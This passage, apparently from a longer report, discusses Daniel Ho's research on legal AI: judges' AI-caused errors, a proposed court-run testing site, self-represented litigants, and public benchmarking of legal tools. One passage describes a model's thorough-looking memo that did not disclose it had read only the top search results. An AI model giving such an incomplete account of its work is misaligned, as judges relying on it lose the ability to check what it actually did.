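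Ho's broader point doesn't depend on this example, since companies do tune their models on human ratings. The example would prove little about Newsom's method anyway, because a model can overuse one word and still describe accurately what another means. Ho and Martin cite two other findings that bear on the method more directly. In one experiment, language models did about as well as judges at predicting the meaning most people would give a phrase, which supports Newsom's approach. Other research found that models' answers about ordinary meaning change sharply with the exact wording of the question, so a judge, or a lawyer arguing to one, could keep rephrasing until the preferred answer appeared. Newsom's rule that judges publish their questions would not reveal discarded versions unless judges published those too.

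Ho also worries about how a model's training text may influence American law. In a 2024 article, he and Peter Henderson of Princeton warned that computer analysis of large bodies of text can favor the language of elites, or draw on foreign law that several justices refuse to use when interpreting the Constitution. A judge might then rely on sources she would reject if a lawyer cited them.

Ho's sharpest remark on judges and AI, "It's playing Russian roulette with the law," appears on Stanford Law School's page for the 2024 Bloomberg Law article *Law Clerk vs. AI?* The article opens with Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who was testing whether an AI tool could summarize trial testimony as well as his clerks, and then turns to Newsom's concurrence. Ho was more likely talking about judges who rely on a model to interpret the law than about Rodriguez's test, since only the clerks' work would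 enter the court record and Rodriguez planned to publish the comparison.

### Errors from the bench

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. National Law Review's *AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025) lists misnamed parties, nonexistent declarations and fabricated quotations. The courts gave no explanation at first. In October, answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Neals attributed the errors to a law student's use of AI, and Wingate said a law clerk had used an AI tool. Both said a draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review.

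Ho and Martin mention the episode without naming either judge. They note that one order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and reported motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. A mistake in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief because a ruling has legal force until the judge withdraws it.

Neals banned his staff from using AI in research and drafting. Other judges disagreed with that response. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard of San Diego, who uses AI routinely and trains other judges on it, advises them to "run towards technology, not away from it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The National Law Review piece also opposes bans and argues that overloaded courts need better tools. It says a new class of products for judges produces no hallucinated cases, but gives no test results.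 Ho had already found a similar claim by LexisNexis to be unreliable.

### A testing environment run by the courts

In Lawfare in August 2026, Ho and Olivia Martin, a law and economics student at RegLab, addressed whether courts should use AI themselves. That was the most consistent question when they spoke to federal judges at a conference the month before. They cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool for work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. About 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, another 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

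They reject a ban because lawyers will keep using AI, and judges who have never tried it will struggle to question its output. A ban would also be hard to enforce against a clerk with a phone, and it is unclear how it would apply to a Google search that returns an AI summary.

Leaving the choice to each judge has different risks. A judge with a personal account can tell the vendor not to train on her questions, but it may still keep them. If the vendor later appeared in her court, it could have a record of her thinking that its opponent would never see. Ho and Martin also want to stop vendors from giving judges a special version of a product. They recall that Uber identified regulators investigating it and showed them an app full of "phantom cars" that never came.

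The judges in the survey were more likely to use AI from familiar legal providers such as Westlaw and Lexis than general chatbots. Ho and Martin call exclusive reliance on these products a "fatal mistake". When RegLab looked for every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's tool found less than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to compare open-meetings laws in ten states. Westlaw's tool analyzed a law on municipal pensions for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude also made mistakes but did substantially better on at least seven states. One question is too little to rank the products, but it shows that a familiar legal brand doesn't guarantee a better answer.

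Courts could also build their own system. South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop a sentencing model. Ho and Martin think this is beyond American courts, which are short of staff and still struggle to manage documents.

They propose a "playground" instead, a secure website where judges and clerks can put the same question to models from several companies. The judiciary would run the site, control who can log in, and keep records of the tests, while the models stayed on the companies' computers. Contracts would forbid the companies from keeping judges' questions or training on them, and would require the companies to give notice when a model changed. The system would record which version gave each answer, because an update could change the result a month later. Judges would start with public records only, check answers against cases whose outcomes they know,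 and meet regularly to share what had failed.

One of their demonstrations shows what judges might learn this way. They asked Claude Fable 5 to review the public comments on a federal agency's repeal of its environmental rules and assess whether the agency had answered certain objections. In 18 minutes, it searched a file of 88,800 comments and wrote a memo with citations that a reader could check. The memo looked thorough, but it did not show that the model had read only the top ten results of each search and so might have missed an objection that only one group had raised. A judge would have needed the record of the model's steps to see this.

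Stanford runs a similar site for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. It adapted free software and operates the site with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. A court system would probably pay more for security and would have to find the engineers.

Keeping testing separate from use is a harder problem. The starting limit would protect confidential material, but because briefs and precedents are public records, a judge could still ask a model about the case in front of her. Ho and Martin write that the judiciary need not decide yet which tasks AI should perform, but in practice it would need at least a temporary answer before opening the site. The federal courts' administrative office has issued interim guidance that cautions against handing core judicial functions to AI, though it has not made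 the text public.

The playground might also produce weaker evidence than Ho usually asks for. Guha and colleagues argue that the public bodies that oversee legal practice lack the expertise to build sound tests of AI. A website would not give them that expertise. Judges who try a few questions could be too impressed by a fluent answer or too alarmed by a bad one. Still, some courts are buying AI with even less evidence. Los Angeles County's trial court has a contract worth about $314,000 that includes plans to test one company's tool in criminal and family cases. CalMatters reports that the company has not published the results of its own accuracy tests.

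## People without lawyers and the case for public testing

Ho worries most about AI errors when no one with legal training is there to catch them. On the Stanford Law School podcast, he said he hoped AI might help people who go to court without a lawyer. He cited estimates that three quarters of people who want a lawyer in ordinary civil cases don't have one. He also said AI seems to help inexperienced people more than experts, though the studies he had in mind looked at people learning a job. But the models his team tested did worst on trial-court decisions and on questions with a mistaken premise, the two areas where he thinks people without lawyers most need help.

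A tenant who finds an eviction notice on her door might ask a chatbot how many days she has to move out. Her question assumes that she must leave when the notice expires, but in most of the United States, a landlord has to sue and win before anyone can remove her, and she can contest the suit. A chatbot that answers on that assumption may count the days correctly and never mention the court case. If she then ignores the court papers, the judge can enter a default judgment against her for not responding. She also hasn't said where she lives, which a lawyer would ask because both state and local law govern evictions. Suzgun gave a similar example, in which someone with a Massachusetts injury claim gets an answer based on California law.

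Ho's evidence for this is indirect. The trial courts in *Large Legal Fictions* were federal, while evictions go through state and local courts. The study also tested models on questions about past decisions, not the questions a tenant would ask. Suzgun blamed the weak results partly on how hard trial-court decisions are to obtain, which is probably even more of a problem for local courts because they publish few written opinions. So the inference is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and its results come from old models. In a later paper, Ho, Guha and colleagues write that there is not yet reliable information on whether ChatGPT or Claude gives accurate legal advice.

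### The three-quarters figure

The figure Ho cited probably comes from the National Center for State Courts (2015), which examined 925,344 civil cases that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. In more than three quarters of them, at least one side, usually the defendant, had no lawyer, according to NCCRC's *Nat'l Center for State Courts* (2015), a summary by a coalition that campaigns for a right to counsel in civil cases.

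Ho presented this share of cases as a share of people. If one of the two parties lacked a lawyer in three quarters of cases, only three eighths of the parties lacked one. Court records also don't show who wanted a lawyer. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) correctly gives the figure as a share of cases, 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed each year. Even that claim goes further than the data support, because they are more than a decade old, cover about 5% of state civil caseloads and leave out family cases.

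The correction doesn't weaken Ho's argument much. According to the State Justice Institute's *New Report on the Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*, more than half of the cases were small claims, landlord-tenant disputes or low-value debt collection, and three quarters of the judgments were for $5,200 or less. A lawyer would often have cost more than the amount at stake. The typical person without a lawyer in these courts is a defendant who, like the tenant, needs to learn that she should respond and how to do it.

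### Tools run by the courts

David Engstrom is more hopeful than Ho, though he also warns that hallucinations and bias could hurt low-income people most. At a seminar that Stanford HAI described, he saw "massive access-widening potential" in AI that translates legal language, matches a person's problem to a legal solution, or automates some court procedures. He wants courts to provide these tools, and he prefers ones that don't depend on complex legal reasoning.

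Ho's team is building two tools with the Los Angeles Superior Court. One would check default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them. It could catch up to 10% of the problematic ones, which would be a major improvement on manual review, and it would protect people who never use a chatbot or come to court. The other would direct people without lawyers to suitable help. Both are narrow enough to test, as Ho asks when he recommends document review over chatbots that answer everything.

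Such tools may spread slowly. Few courts have the staff to build their own, and rules about who may provide legal services make it harder to rely on private companies. The country also has about 14,000 local court jurisdictions without a common technology system, so a tool that works in Los Angeles may need rebuilding elsewhere.

### More people filing on their own

Meanwhile, people are increasingly representing themselves in federal civil cases without waiting for the courts to offer them anything. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million of these cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant had stayed near 11% for years and was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

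Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the complaint, and was barely noticeable in patent and securities cases. All but six states exceeded their highest pre-ChatGPT count.

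This pattern is consistent with AI having made complaints easier to write, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Shah and Levy say they "do not claim to identify a causal effect", although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven".

Georgetown Law's response disputes that conclusion and offers two other explanations. The first is economic hardship. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But those lawsuits would add self-represented defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. According to the response, the self-represented share also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. That is hard to reconcile with *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation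 in Federal Court* (Gough and Taylor Poppe, 2020), which found no dramatic rise in federal data going back to 1999.

The second explanation, politics, fits the data better. In 2025 the federal government dropped or rolled back 42 consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which may have left people to sue for themselves. Consumer protection and civil rights are two of the areas where self-represented filings grew. But politics can't explain the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration changed. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part.

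Georgetown Law also criticizes the study for treating these litigants as a burden on courts. The number of docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in the first 180 days of a case rose by 38% in self-represented cases, but it also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers. Outcomes hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. If chatbots were misleading people on a large scale, one might expect worse results. But the study didn't compare people who used AI with people who didn't, and federal plaintiffs differ from tenants facing eviction in a local court.

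### Legibility and the choices behind a benchmark

The tenant can't learn from filing statistics whether to trust a chatbot's answer. Someone has to test the chatbot, and in *There is no free benchmark* Guha and colleagues argue that such testing should be public. They call a field "legible" when the public can find benchmark results for the systems commonly used in it. A field can be legible in this sense even if nobody understands the inner workings of those systems. They compare this to medicine, where researchers can't judge a drug's safety from its molecular structure alone and have to test it on people.

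A published score is only as good as the test behind it, and the paper identifies six choices that shape a benchmark:

- The task to test. A benchmark for summarizing opinions won't show whether a tool can draft a brief.
- The questions. Harder or easier examples of the same task can produce very different scores, which may explain why Thomson Reuters reported a much lower error rate than Ho's team found.
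- The procedure for running the test. Google once reported that its Gemini model beat GPT-4 on a general-knowledge benchmark after using an unusual prompting method. Under equal conditions, GPT-4 did better.
- The measurements. One AI system for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated and were most at risk.
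- The systems to include. Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, let some companies test many versions privately and release only the best one.
- How much to publish. Openness lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also lets developers train on the questions.

The paper's example of a misleading test comes from Paxton AI, a legal AI company that announced "94%+ accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to the paper, Paxton had tested whether its tool could tell when one case explicitly overruled another, a task so easy that programs which only count words get nearly perfect scores.

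The paper seems to have combined two announcements. The easy test comes from the earlier one, in which Paxton AI reported 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples for its citator, a tool that checks whether a case is still good law. The headline comes from a July 2024 announcement about a different test, with eight kinds of question drawn from the data behind *Large Legal Fictions*. Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024) linked the later announcement to the fallout from the Stanford study of legal research tools.

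The headline is misleading too, for other reasons. Paxton AI's table shows that the tool answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, got 5.3% wrong and declined 11.4%. The company reached 93.82% by excluding the declined questions. It had also dropped three of the eleven tasks in the published data, which never included the study's hardest questions, such as those about a case's central holding. Ho's team had asked models to answer from memory, whereas Paxton's tool could draw on stored information about the cases. To its credit, Paxton disclosed all this and released its detailed results, so outsiders can see what the 94% means.

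### Who could run the tests

Guha and colleagues conclude that no single group in the legal world can be relied on to test legal AI well. Vendors have the money and technical skill, but they want to sell products and can choose tasks that make those products look good. Client confidentiality may also stop them from seeing how lawyers use their tools, so even an honest vendor may write unrealistic test questions.

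Law firms know how they use these tools, but a firm that finds out which product is best gains an advantage over its competitors, so it has little reason to share what it found. Firms could pool their testing, but the largest would probably pay the most and steer the tests toward corporate work.

Academics have less reason to favor a product, and Ho's team showed that they can test legal AI tools. But they usually lack money and access. Thomson Reuters, for example, at first refused the team's requests for access. Journals also reward a new benchmark more than a rerun of an old one on current models, although the rerun may be more useful to a lawyer choosing a product. Courts, bar associations and government agencies have a duty to the public, but few have the expertise or budget for testing.

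The authors therefore match their proposals to the money available. With a large budget, one independent body would choose the tasks, write the questions, test many systems and publish results regularly, perhaps every year. Their model is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which has tested face recognition since 1994. Companies submit their systems, and NIST runs them on images it keeps private. Buyers can compare products and see how each performs on different groups of people. The authors say recent government cuts have made NIST less likely to run legal testing, and suggest a large law-focused foundation as an alternative.

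An organization could coordinate a consortium with about a tenth of that budget. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would supply money and expert graders, and vendors would give technical support. Bar associations could count lawyers' help toward their required training. The authors cite MLPerf, a joint effort by universities and companies to measure the performance of AI hardware. They acknowledge that law firms might want to keep results to themselves for a while, since outsiders could otherwise benefit without paying.

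With a tenth of that amount, they recommend funding small research grants, giving priority to tools for people who can't afford lawyers. A law firm can run at least a basic test of a product, but a tenant can't. A grant might pay to test chatbots on questions about housing, bankruptcy or child custody. This is the cheapest of the three plans and the one most closely related to the problem Ho described on the podcast.

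Ho cites e-discovery as a precedent from within law. It replaced the practice of having junior lawyers read through boxes of documents. He said on the podcast that a series of investments involving NIST produced standards for computer searches, so opposing lawyers could argue about which search terms to use and how good the results had to be.

The public testing Ho now wants is harder than either precedent, because an answer to a legal question can be partly right, or right in one state and wrong in another. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and lawyers can usually decide whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit.

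### Leaks, local law and cost

Language models train on text from across the web, so test questions posted online are likely to end up in their training data. A later model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. Ho and his coauthors write in *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) that public benchmarks now seem to come with "expiration dates". NIST avoids this by keeping its data private, but outsiders then can't check the questions. A private test by a body with nothing to sell still deserves more trust than a vendor's private test, and the tester could publish a sample.

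Local law is harder to test. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray everywhere, but the right answer to an eviction question can change from county to county and from year to year. Guha and colleagues say a meaningful test might need a version for every county, every year. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so 50 questions for each would mean writing more than 150,000 answers and keeping them up to date. Testers could sample counties to get a reasonable estimate of how often a chatbot errs on average, but a tenant still wouldn't know how well it does in her county.

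Hiring experts also makes testing expensive. Ordinary data labeling costs $15 to $30 an hour, while lawyers can charge clients more than $1,000. Guha and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 500 contracts with 13,000 expert labels. Volunteers made it, including law students who each trained for 70 to 100 hours. It would otherwise have cost more than $2 million, or about $150 a label. Using a language model to grade answers is far cheaper, but Guha and colleagues warn that such graders tend to favor long answers and those from their own underlying model. They add that tests this expensive tend to reflect the interests of institutions that can pay, which could hold back AI for everyone else. That is a good reason to put grant money into access to justice first.

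### Newer benchmarks

According to the paper, which PNAS accepted on October 1, 2025, no public benchmarks existed for large parts of legal practice, including drafting briefs and answering research questions. This was out of date by the time the paper appeared in July 2026.

Later in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a study of legal research that used 200 questions, with model answers, from law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The study's arrangement is close to the consortium that Ho and his coauthors proposed, and it shows that firms will contribute.

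Vendors could also choose whether to take part in the Vals study. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not join, and that vLex, another legal research company, withdrew before publication. As a result, the study produced no new public scores for the Westlaw and Lexis products, the two that Ho's team had tested most prominently. Vals allows any vendor to withdraw before the results come out, so a vendor that expects a bad score can keep it private. This probably makes the published scores look better than the market as a whole. Vals also disclosed that at least one of the companies it tested was a customer.

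The Vals results also do not carry over easily to people without lawyers. Lawyers wrote the questions, and Vals told each system which jurisdiction's law to search, information the tenant did not give. Scores were 14 points lower on average on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

Vals AI now also runs *Legal Research Bench*, a continuing test of AI models on legal research that uses private questions. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max was half a point behind and cost $0.59 a question, compared with $8.74 for Gemini. An answer has to pass every criterion, so these scores don't mean that the models have become worse since 2025. Regular updates address one of Ho's complaints, that evaluations go out of date. But the ranking compares general models, so a lawyer can't tell from it how a legal product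 built on one of them will perform.

The largest new benchmark comes from a vendor. In May 2026 Harvey, a legal AI company valued at $11 billion, released its Legal Agent Benchmark, which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 grading criteria, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). Harvey published only part of the data. Vals AI runs the benchmark on unpublished tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a separate version with 120 private tasks. Outside testers and private tasks make it harder to cheat, but Harvey still decided what to test. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) explains that the tasks follow the way large law firms assign and review work. That differs from the situation of a tenant with an eviction notice, who has no file of client documents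 to hand over and no partner to review the result.
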